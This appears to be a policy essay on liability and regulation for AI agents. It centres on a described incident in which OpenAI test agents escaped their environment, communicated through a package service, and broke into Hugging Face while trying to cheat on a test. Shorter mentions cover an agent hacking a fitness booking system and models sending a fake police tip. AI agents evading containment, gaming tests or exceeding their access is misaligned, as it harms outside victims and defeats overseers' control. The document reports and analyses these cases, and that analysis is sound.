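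OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved the system during the investigation, when it knew what to look for. Even so, the need to measure the model's full abilities was no reason to leave monitoring off, because a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning does not weaken the model.

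OpenAI also needed people to act on its existing alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) takes its headline from the failure to do so. On 27 June, staff correctly traced an alert to agents that were using the package service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, but they let the run continue. The leaders who handled the outage a week later did not realize how important the agents' notes were, though another team had seen the notes in May. OpenAI therefore had much of the information it needed, but that information had not reached people who both understood it and could stop the test.

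Since the incident, OpenAI has required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good default because staff must justify continuing. It would have helped on 27 June only if the system had ranked that day's alert among the most severe.

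The alert that finally led to action, on 19 July, was about an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure that had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's monitoring thus protected OpenAI better than it protected outsiders, and Hugging Face had to detect the break-in on its own.

### Telling the victim and the public

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents promptly, on the same day it linked them to the break-in. By then, nine days had passed since the break-in and almost eight weeks since the agents created the repository in May.

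Delay harms victims because they have to assume the worst about an unknown attacker. For four days after it disclosed the intrusion, Hugging Face could not rule out that the attacker was a criminal who planned to sell its data or attack again. OpenAI could have told it which accounts the agents had used, where they had stored the stolen files, and that they were trying to cheat on a test.

Legal deadlines for notice often run from the moment a company becomes aware of a problem. Under UK data protection law, for example, an organisation must usually report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If a company isn't monitoring for problems, the deadline may never start, so a duty to give notice achieves little without a duty to monitor. The UK rule also applies mainly to the organisation whose data was exposed, which here would be Hugging Face, although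 OpenAI knew more about the cause.

The other outsiders needed notice too. OpenAI said in its July update that it was notifying the owners of the services its agents had entered. The account holders also need to know that their credentials are exposed and that somebody has used them, and notifying the service owners is not quite the same as telling them.

Public disclosure serves other companies that may face similar attacks or run similar tests. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned the research model and admitted that both had reduced safeguards. It described the test environment as "highly isolated" and did not mention the escapes in May and June, though it may not yet have pieced them together. A week later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's account with the short update from the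 company responsible.

OpenAI gave a fuller timeline at a security conference on 5 August and published its technical report three weeks later. The report includes facts that reflect badly on the company, such as its decision not to stop the run in June. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour. Some delay was justified, because describing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. That reason does not apply to the missed warnings, which OpenAI could have disclosed as soon as it found them.

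### Repair

OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate, and reported the flaws in the package service to JFrog, the company that makes it. It also gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work. Hugging Face had lacked such access when it first tried to analyse the intruder's activity with commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines instead.

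Guardrails therefore held back the victim while the attacking agents ran with many of theirs removed. Hugging Face did not conclude that the filters should be removed. A better remedy would be for developers to set up in advance a fast way for organisations under attack to prove who they are and get help.

Neither OpenAI's July statement nor its August summary mentions compensation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Intent matters to blame and to any criminal case, but an accidental attack costs as much to clean up as a deliberate one. OpenAI should have offered to pay the reasonable costs of the investigation and repairs. Hugging Face may have preferred cooperation to money, and it was well placed to negotiate, but someone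 with an account on one of the other four services probably wasn't.

### The Information Commission's enquiries

On 8 October 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commission (usually called the ICO), announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent testing and deployment of agents. The institute is a government body that tests advanced models. According to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), some agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels and accessed external systems such as Hugging Face.

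By August, Anthropic as well as OpenAI had disclosed unexpected or concerning behaviour by AI systems during testing, as the law firm TLT (2026) noted in a briefing. The ICO's announcement did not match incidents to companies, so Meta's presence on the list does not by itself show that a Meta agent broke into anyone's systems.

Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). In an earlier report, quoted in JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, the ICO had already said that organisations remain responsible for the data their agents process, because they can still control what an agent is authorised to do and which information it can access.

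The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* describes compliance with data protection law as a minimum for both developers and deployers. On that view, OpenAI could not avoid the law by calling itself only a developer. Calling the incident a test would not exempt OpenAI either, because the law applies to the handling of personal data whether or not a product is on sale.

The ICO has not found that any of these organisations broke the law, and *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) stresses that these are enquiries, not penalties. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO has gone further in another case, opening formal investigations into X and xAI over the Grok AI system. The ICO also warned that it would intervene where organisations expose people to avoidable harm or lack adequate safeguards. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission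 opened an investigation after the intrusion.

The ICO collected evidence on the risks of agents until 20 November, for use in new guidance and a statutory code of practice. The code could settle some questions the intrusion left open, such as whether a company must monitor its internal tests and whom it must tell if an agent escapes from one.

Even a strict code would cover only part of the harm. Data protection law protects people whose personal information an agent takes or uses, such as the holders of the exposed accounts. It does not protect a company's source code as such, or cover the cost of rebuilding its servers. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer data, which may matter more to the ICO than the four stolen repositories.

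## United States law and the defence that the AI acted on its own

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, agrees with the ICO that an agent's autonomy does not excuse anyone. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that Ferguson also said that when companies had claimed an AI system escaped human control, audit trails later showed the system had followed its instructions.

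Agents do not always follow orders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when the company had told them to find flaws in test software, and the agent at PocketOS violated its written rules. But as Brinsa points out, the PocketOS agent never went beyond the access it had. A company supplies its agent's access even when it did not order the particular act, and that is a better reason to hold the company responsible than the idea that agents only follow orders.

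On 30 September, a senior FTC official told Reuters that the agency was investigating the whole industry. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes plans to demand information and compel testimony from executives at leading developers and at METR, the research group that had examined the behaviour of OpenAI's models. The official said that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies, but that the Hugging Face intrusion made them more urgent. Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation and declined to say more.

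### What the FTC can act against

No statute, rule or court decision has yet adopted Ferguson's view of agents, as Brinsa stresses, and an investigation does not establish that anyone did wrong. A company does not break the law merely by lacking detailed logs, although it will struggle to answer the FTC's questions without them. It therefore seems premature to read Ferguson's interest in audit trails as creating a de facto federal standard for such logs, as Zweifel-Keegan does in *A view from DC*.

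The FTC's main power comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Unfairness and deception have separate tests.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Implied claims count too, and a proposed FTC policy statement applies this to what companies imply about an AI system's suitability for a task. If the travel company in the rebooking case advertised that its agent always checks with customers before changing a ticket, and the agent didn't, the advertisement would be deceptive. Without such a promise, a deception case would be much harder.

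A practice can be unfair whatever the company claimed about it. The FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A small loss to each person can count as substantial injury if enough people suffer it. The third requirement resembles the Hand formula because it compares the harm with what people would lose if the practice stopped.

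The Lisbon customer never saw the exchange, so she could not reasonably have avoided it. If the same thing happened to many customers, and an inexpensive approval step would have prevented it, the FTC would have a plausible unfairness case against the travel company. The test fits outsiders less well when they are businesses. Hugging Face's repair bills are not obviously consumer injury, though harm to people with accounts on the site would be.

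Data security cases offer a precedent for using this power to require guardrails. In 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC could treat weak security at the hotel group Wyndham as unfair, even though criminals had stolen the data. But in 2018, another appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because its requirement to run a reasonable security programme was too vague to enforce. An order about agents would therefore need to name particular measures, such as getting a customer's approval before the agent uses their last free change.

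The FTC has weaker powers than the CMA to make companies pay. It generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, and people harmed by the breach cannot sue under that section. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use Section 13(b), its main route to court, to recover consumers' money. PYMNTS reported that FTC Commissioner Mark Meador asked Congress in April 2026 to restore that power. Until Congress does, the FTC may find it easier to make a company change its conduct than to get compensation for its customers.

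### The Rytr case

Ferguson has opposed holding developers liable for everything their software makes possible. In September 2024, when he was one of five commissioners, he dissented from the FTC's settlement with Rytr, an AI writing service with a tool that could generate fake consumer reviews. He argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and that the FTC was stretching its authority by penalising a developer because other people could misuse a general tool. In his view, the provider of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses does wrong only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it to break the law.

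On the same day, Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay, which was accused of deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. He therefore holds a company responsible for what it claims about a product, but not merely because somebody could abuse it. The FTC set aside the Rytr order in December 2025, while he was chairman.

A fake review written with Rytr reaches readers only after a user decides to deceive them, but no such person was involved between OpenAI and Hugging Face. Ferguson could therefore defend Rytr and still want OpenAI held liable, and Reuters reports that he suggested developers should be liable when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks. In the rebooking case, his reasoning would probably protect the laboratory that trained the model from liability, because it supplied a general product with many lawful uses. It would not protect the travel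 company, which gave the agent its powers and offered it to customers.

Ferguson also prefers to wait until harm occurs before acting, as The Record reports in *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*. In April 2026 he told lawmakers that the FTC should use its existing powers and not become an "all-purpose AI regulator", according to Koenig (2026), in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*. The law does not require him to wait, since the unfairness test also covers practices that are only likely to cause injury.

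### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It has been in force since 1 January 2026.

AB 316 prevents a company from blaming its own software under an old doctrine that it might otherwise have used. Under that doctrine, a careless person can sometimes escape liability when somebody else's independent and unexpected act comes between the carelessness and the harm. For example, if a builder leaves a ladder out and an arsonist climbs it to start a fire, the builder may blame the arsonist.

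AB 316 changes the law less than it may appear to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant winning with this defence, and cited Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as a failed attempt. A letter from the University of San Diego (2025) urging Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill described it as clarifying what even its opponents thought the law should be. Still, the bill saves claimants the cost of fighting the defence and stops a future court from accepting it for a more capable agent.

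Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence of how an AI system behaved. Legislators later added a clause that preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. AB 316 therefore does not create strict liability. The claimant must still prove that the AI system caused the harm and that the harm was a foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct, as the law firm Baker Botts explains.

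A company may therefore argue in court that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, but not that the agent acted on its own. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes a prediction from an earlier analysis that the bill would also rule out arguments about unforeseeable behaviour. The clause added later makes that reading hard to sustain. Whether the foreseeability argument succeeds will depend heavily on how broadly judges describe the harm. A company can seldom predict the exact steps an agent will take, but courts usually ask only whether it could foresee the general kind of harm.

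Suppose a property manager in San Diego uses an agent to arrange repairs and cleaning. An employee asks it to have the vacant flat 41 cleared. The agent books a clearance firm for flat 14 instead, and the crew throws out $6,000 worth of a tenant's furniture. The tenant sues the property manager and the software company that built the agent.

Neither company can defend itself by saying that the agent chose the wrong flat on its own. The tenant still has to show carelessness, perhaps by proving that the manager let the agent order a clearance without staff checking the address. The manager can reply that the agent had handled thousands of bookings without such a mistake. It can also blame the software company for a faulty update, or the crew for emptying the flat even though dinner was on the table.

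Suppose a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the manager, 30% to the clearance firm and 20% to the software company. For financial losses like this one, California law generally lets the tenant collect the whole $6,000 from any defendant at fault. The companies can then divide the loss among themselves according to their shares of fault.

The tenant's case would be harder if the clearance firm also used an agent and the mistake arose while the two agents exchanged messages. Srinivasan (2026) argues that AB 316 assumes a simple chain from developer to deployer to user, and that lawmakers should require records for tracing an act through several agents. Without such records, the tenant may know that some company's software ordered the clearance but be unable to prove whose software got the number wrong.

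### The White House prefers lawsuits

The Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law instead of new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report of 10 October on the policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when creators are "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, also thinks existing liability law works better than new rules.

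There is a good case for this policy. A court can examine a failure that has already happened, while a legislator has to guess which guardrails an agent will need. Claimants can also obtain a company's internal records, which might include a warning like the one OpenAI's staff received in June. A successful claim compensates the victim, which a safety rule alone does not. According to an article in Lawfare, developers are also generally best placed to reduce the risks of their products and can spread the cost through their prices. However, the PocketOS deletion showed that another company sometimes controls the best guardrail.

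The policy also stems from distrust of the industry's motives. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for permission under competition law for rival companies to coordinate a slower pace of development. Ferguson said, as a personal opinion and without naming a company, that people should be "deeply suspicious" of firms that seek such exemptions while also lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Large companies can afford to comply with rules that would keep smaller ones out.

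Some of the administration's opponents also favour using existing law. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, wants it enforced against "dangerous, unvetted products". But people who favour enforcing existing laws may still think them insufficient.

The administration has used voluntary commitments and public warnings as well as lawsuits. On 29 September, leading AI companies agreed at the White House to establish voluntary standards. Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC could enforce such commitments, presumably by treating a broken public promise as deceptive. On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The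 group said it would not tolerate delay, but it is not clear that ignoring the warning would break any law.

### When nobody told the agent to do harm

Existing law is difficult to rely on mainly because much of it concerns what people intend. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorisation. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) explains why this is hard when no person at the company asked the agent to attack anyone.

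Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face intrusion would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached. But Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not look to the current Act for a charge.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, replies that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do, and that a company that lets it happen again after several incidents does so at least knowingly. This is a strong argument that later companies were careless, or even reckless. It is a weaker argument for liability under the Act, because a company can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing that one of them is now inside a particular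 company's servers. Parts of the Act punish reckless damage, but only when the intruder gained access intentionally. Victims who sue under the Act face a similar problem, because they must show that the defendant violated it.

Negligence does not require intent, so it covers more of these cases. But the usual limits on claims for purely financial loss apply, and an agent's victims often lose time, data or business rather than property. This can leave a gap in liability that would not exist if a person had done the same thing. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, while existing law held nobody responsible. Ayres and Balkin propose a presumption that a program intends the foreseeable results of its actions, which would fill part of the gap. In *Liability Could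 Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

Gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers, according to *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), published in the law and policy journal Just Security on 2 December. A developer is hard to hold liable when another company has deployed its model, because the developer usually has no contract with the victim and can point to the deployer's choice of tools and permissions. Product liability could remove the need to prove carelessness in some cases, but American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over the chatbot app Character.AI to go ahead. OpenAI is easier to hold liable for the July intrusion than the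 laboratory in the rebooking case would be, because OpenAI ran the agents itself.

Members of Congress have proposed different ways to close the gap. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. It might help a future victim in Hugging Face's position, but it would do nothing for a traveller whose agent picked the wrong Sunday. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, so victims would not have to identify a missing guardrail. But if the draft left deployers out, the developer would be liable even when the travel company could have prevented the harm by changing one setting.

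Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would instead create a federal framework for agents that serve consumers, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is closer to the kind of advance rule-setting that the White House prefers to avoid.

### Does liability after harm produce guardrails before it?

In theory, the threat of lawsuits leads companies to install guardrails to avoid paying damages. The California Senate Judiciary Committee defends AB 316 on this basis, arguing that the prospect of liability leads companies to invest in testing and monitoring. The threat works only if a company expects to pay for most of the harm it causes.

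In the rebooking case, approvals for risky actions cost £8,000 a year and prevent £48,000 of harm. If every victim sued and won, a company that skipped the approvals would save £8,000 but pay £48,000. If only one in ten did, it would pay £4,800, so skipping the approvals would be cheaper. The company has a financial reason to add them only if it expects to pay for more than a sixth of the harm.

Many victims would never sue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The person who lost the place might have assumed it was a booking error, and few people would hire a lawyer over a missed class even if they knew what had happened.

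American courts allow class actions, in which many people combine small claims into one case. But a company can often block them by requiring customers, in its terms, to go to private arbitration individually. Outsiders, who never agreed to those terms, are freer to sue together if they can find each other and show that they suffered a similar wrong. Courts could also multiply damages to make up for victims who never sue, but punitive damages generally require conduct much worse than carelessness.

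Even a victim with a large loss can have trouble proving the case. The evidence is mostly in the company's logs, but the company may never have kept any, or may have deleted them after a month, before the victim sued. If several companies supplied parts of an agent, the victim may have to sue all of them to find out which one made the mistake.

A contested lawsuit can also take years, and the company may have replaced the model several times before a court decides that a guardrail was necessary. The ruling can guide later companies, but it offers little protection to people harmed by similar agents in the meantime. A settlement may offer even less protection, because the parties can keep the facts private.

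Some defendants can't pay damages, which weakens strict liability as much as negligence. Like the travel company with £2 million in assets, they have no financial reason to prevent losses larger than they could pay. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers were willing to cover AI.

Liability can even discourage companies from testing their agents thoroughly. Testing may reveal a danger, and a claimant can then use the results to prove that the harm was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the threat of lawsuits can deter leading developers from investigating and disclosing risks that society relies on them to find. He calls for regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers do this work. Companies also have a reason to test, since one that never tested its agent looks careless in court. But this matters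 only if the victim gets to court, while a damaging test result exists as soon as it is recorded.

*The Stick the Carrot and the Net*, a 2025 report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares liability with two other approaches. One gives companies immunity in exchange for audits and transparency, and the other compensates victims regardless of fault. SB 813, a bill before California's legislature in 2025, proposed a mild version of the first. If an approved private body had certified an AI system, the company would have been presumed not liable for harm the system caused, though a claimant could have rebutted the presumption. This would reward companies for acting early, but its value would depend on how strict the certifier was. People with small claims could get money more easily from a compensation fund than through a court, but the fund would give companies little reason to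 improve unless careless ones paid more into it.

Lawsuits are therefore a better response to a break-in at Hugging Face than to thousands of wrongly exchanged tickets. Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it, had staff who could reconstruct the attack, and learned within days that a wealthy company was responsible. The Lisbon customer would have a modest claim and little evidence, and an arbitration clause might keep her out of court. The threat of a lawsuit from people like her would be more credible if companies had to keep logs, tell people when an agent has harmed them, and carry enough insurance to pay. Legislators could set these rules in advance without predicting how the next agent will fail.

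## Personal AI agents in the UK: acting in the user's interest

People with small losses gain little from lawsuits, so they depend more on rules that apply before an agent causes harm. British regulators have begun to spell out what they expect of companies that offer consumers personal agents to deal with shops, banks and other services for them. Unlike the rebooking agent, which worked for the travel company, a personal agent is supposed to work for its user, even if its maker also earns money from the businesses it deals with.

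### When the agent works for the buyer

Suppose a woman in Leeds asks a personal agent to find a washing machine for £400 or less and have it delivered by Friday. A shop's own agent would offer her that shop's machines, and she would know it worked for the shop. She expects her own agent to look everywhere and choose the best machine for her. But if one shop pays the agent's maker a commission, the maker has a reason to favour that shop, and she may never see the machines the agent passed over.

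The total harm can be large even if nobody notices their share of it. In a hypothetical example, ten million people each make 20 purchases a year through an agent, and commissions lead it to choose an option that is £2 more expensive for one of those purchases. Each person loses £2 a year, which nobody would sue over, but together they lose £20 million.

The agent's maker could also profit from what the agent knows. The woman has told it she will pay up to £400, and a shop that learned this would have little reason to offer her the machine for £340. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents "a dream scenario" for surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set a different price for each customer.

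### Meta's Muse

Meta, which earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, launched its personal agent Muse in North America in September 2026 and in the UK on 24 November. *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK* (Clifton, 2026) reports that it was the first agent product from a Big Tech company in Britain. Muse had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada by early November, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026).

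Muse can compare prices, buy things, book trips and manage appointments. It can also send emails, chase refunds and continue long tasks after the user closes the app (Faisal, 2026, *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK*). To do this, it needs access to the user's apps and accounts. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) lists Sainsbury's, Argos, Currys, easyJet and Trainline among its British partners. With some partners, Muse can open the user's linked account to find a booking or repeat an order, and with others it browses the website.

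Meta says Muse asks for approval before important actions such as purchases and emails. This step protects the user from purchases she does not want, but not from a biased choice, because she does not see the products the agent rejected.

Muse is free for adults, with optional paid plans. A partnership with a shop need not involve a commission, but a free service has to make money somehow. Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026). The promise is valuable but narrow, because it does not necessarily cover records of what the user bought and does not stop a shop from paying for a better place in the agent's results.

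Meta made its terms fairer after talks with the CMA, but the CMA has not said which clauses changed, so users cannot tell whether the changes dealt with conflicts of interest. The CMA did not formally approve Muse. Separately, the ICO asked Meta in October about its testing and deployment of agents, and Meta later voluntarily committed to giving the ICO information about the technology, users' experience of it and Meta's own assessments.

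### Six questions about a personal agent

On 30 October the CMA, the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator Ofcom published their joint statement on personal agents through the DRCF. According to a CIO report cited in KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026), the statement repeats the DRCF's earlier point that autonomy does not make a deployer less responsible, and explains how existing law applies to these agents, including consumer and data protection law and the rules on payments and cyber security. The DRCF cannot break a deadlock between its members (Rijo, *DRCF*, 2026), so each regulator still has to enforce its own rules.

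The regulators' concerns come down to six questions, about visibility, authority, data use, commercial interests, accountability and redress.

The woman in Leeds should be able to look up which shops the agent searched, which machines it rejected and what it has done so far. The shop should be able to tell that an agent is placing the order and which company runs it. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) explains that some agents already sign their requests digitally, but others work inside the user's own browser and may look exactly like the customer. But identification can work against the user, because a shop that recognises an agent can block it or quote it a higher price.

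A good answer about authority would specify what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when its permission runs out. Here, the agent could buy one washing machine, for £400 including delivery, by Friday, but would need fresh approval to add an extended warranty. The user should be able to withdraw her permission at any time, and the shop or bank should be able to check that permission. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the DRCF's March paper, adds that a person's involvement in decisions with legal or other significant effects must be more than a formality.

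The agent needs the woman's address, her budget and the width of the gap under her counter, but not every email she has ever received, even though access to her whole inbox may be the easiest way to find the delivery confirmation. Lewis Silkin compares agents to employees, who should see only what they need to know. The maker should say what data each kind of task requires and how long it keeps the data, and should ask separately before using any of it for advertising. It should also avoid revealing her £400 limit to sellers. Her friends deserve protection too, since their messages are in her inbox and they never agreed to let an agent read them.

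The maker should disclose its commercial interests beside the recommendation, including who pays it and whether the payment affected the choice. A line in the terms saying that it "may receive commission" would not tell the user whether the agent chose the machine for its quality or for the commission. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found no requirement or standard mechanism for disclosing such conflicts of interest. In Britain, general consumer law may partly fill the gap. The CMA says companies must not omit key information from what they tell consumers at sign-up and during use, and a commission that changes a recommendation would seem to count.

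Accountability is simpler in one way than it was at PocketOS, because Meta both develops and runs Muse. But the user takes on part of a deployer's role when she chooses which accounts to connect. She should not be answerable for everything the agent does in them, since Meta controls how it behaves once it has access. A satisfactory solution would make one company accountable for the agent, whoever supplied its parts, and require it to keep records the user can see.

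For redress, she needs a person to complain to, a deadline for a reply, and a way to get her money back without first proving whether the agent, the shop or the bank made the mistake. The Financial Ombudsman Service settles consumers' disputes for free, but generally only those with financial businesses that the FCA regulates. If the agent's maker is not one of them, she may have to go to court.

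### The letter to ministers

On 16 November, eight days before Muse's British launch, the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor, the culture and business secretaries and the Minister for AI. DRCF (2026) describes the letter as an update on the regulators' work and a statement of what they expect from firms bringing personal agents to market. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the regulators' complaint in the letter that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators", although some firms had come forward early.

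A company has no general duty to consult regulators before it launches an agent, but it must comply with the law from the first day, and early talks with regulators make that easier. An approval screen or an unfair term is simpler to change before launch, because millions of users and dozens of retailers may later build their habits and systems around it. But these talks are private, so users have to trust that the regulator asked for the right changes, as they do with Muse's terms.

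KBY Technologies, drawing on two published accounts of the letter, reports that the regulators want firms to assess the risks and put safeguards in place before launch. The risks they named were fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data, and misleading recommendations or decisions. They also said that companies such as banks and telecoms firms that make deals with the makers of agents keep their obligations to customers who deal with them through an agent.

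The letter is mainly about consumers, and Loosemore argues that the government should be equally clear about public services. An agent that fills in a benefits form wrongly could cost someone their income, and there is no rival department to switch to. He knew of no senior government figure who had published a position on how public services would respond to such agents.

### When a personal agent becomes a financial service

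The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) appeared on the day Muse launched in Britain. It covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as banks and other financial firms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that whether a company needs FCA authorisation depends on what its agent does, not on what the company calls itself.

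An agent that explains the difference between two kinds of savings account is only giving information. If it recommends that a user put £5,000 into a particular fund, it may be giving financial advice. Introducing the user to a lender may be credit broking, and starting a transfer from their bank account may be a payment service. Financial advice, credit broking and payment services can all require authorisation, and a company that carries on regulated business without it generally commits a crime.

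It is hard to keep a personal agent's answers from becoming personal advice because the agent knows so much about its user. "What should I do with £5,000?" is a general question to a search engine, but an agent that has read the user's payslips and loan statements may give an answer that amounts to personal advice. An update can also give an agent new powers overnight. The FCA says some products may need authorisation at launch and others may come to need it as they change, so it will keep assessing them. It also wants makers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of the financial information their models generate and to back them up with operational safeguards, so warning users that the agent might move the wrong sum would not be enough.

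FCA-regulated financial firms must also follow the regulator's Consumer Duty. As Albu explains, it requires them to prevent harm they can foresee, tell customers what they need to know, and help them work towards their financial goals. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company supplied the AI. For a bank that offers its own agent, this duty is close to the moral duty of a deployer, but the FCA can enforce it.

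The Consumer Duty protects Muse's users less directly. If Meta's agent does nothing that needs authorisation, the duty applies to the user's bank but not to Meta, though Meta still has to follow consumer and data protection law. The bank might therefore have to help a customer recover from a mistake by an agent it didn't choose and doesn't control.

*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that on 30 November the FCA outlined good and poor practice for firms and said agents need clear limits to protect consumers. For example, a savings agent might let the customer cap transfers at £200 a month, choose which accounts it can use, and switch it off with one tap. A design that instead asks her to tick a single box allowing the agent to "manage your money" gets her consent but does not leave her in control.

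### A duty of loyalty

Stanford HAI proposes that companies behind consumer agents owe their users a duty of loyalty, particularly in areas such as finance and healthcare. Lawyers and trustees already owe this duty to the people they act for. It concerns whose interests someone serves, unlike a duty of care, which concerns how well they do the work.

English law applies the duty strictly. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a solicitor acting for a family trust used what he had learned in that role to buy shares in a company. He acted honestly and the trust also made money, but the House of Lords made him give up his profit, less payment for his work, because the trust had not given informed consent.

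If the same rule applied to personal agents, the agent's maker would owe the user any secret commission it took on the washing machine, even if the agent had chosen the best machine under £400. She would not have to prove that she got a worse deal, which would be almost impossible for someone who never saw the alternatives.

Courts may not impose this duty of loyalty on their own. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commission from the lenders. It held that the dealers owed their customers no duty of loyalty, because they were plainly pursuing their own interest in selling cars. Meta could similarly argue that everyone knows it is a business. A user could reasonably reply that a company offering an agent to act on her behalf has come closer to promising loyalty than a car dealer has. But the company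 writes the terms and could use them to deny any such promise.

The best objection to the proposal is that strict loyalty could end free AI agents. Meta sells advertising to so many businesses that it has a possible conflict of interest in almost any purchase. It would have to give up that income or ask repeatedly for informed consent, and users would soon click through the requests without reading them. People who could not afford a subscription might lose a useful service to avoid a loss of £2 a year.

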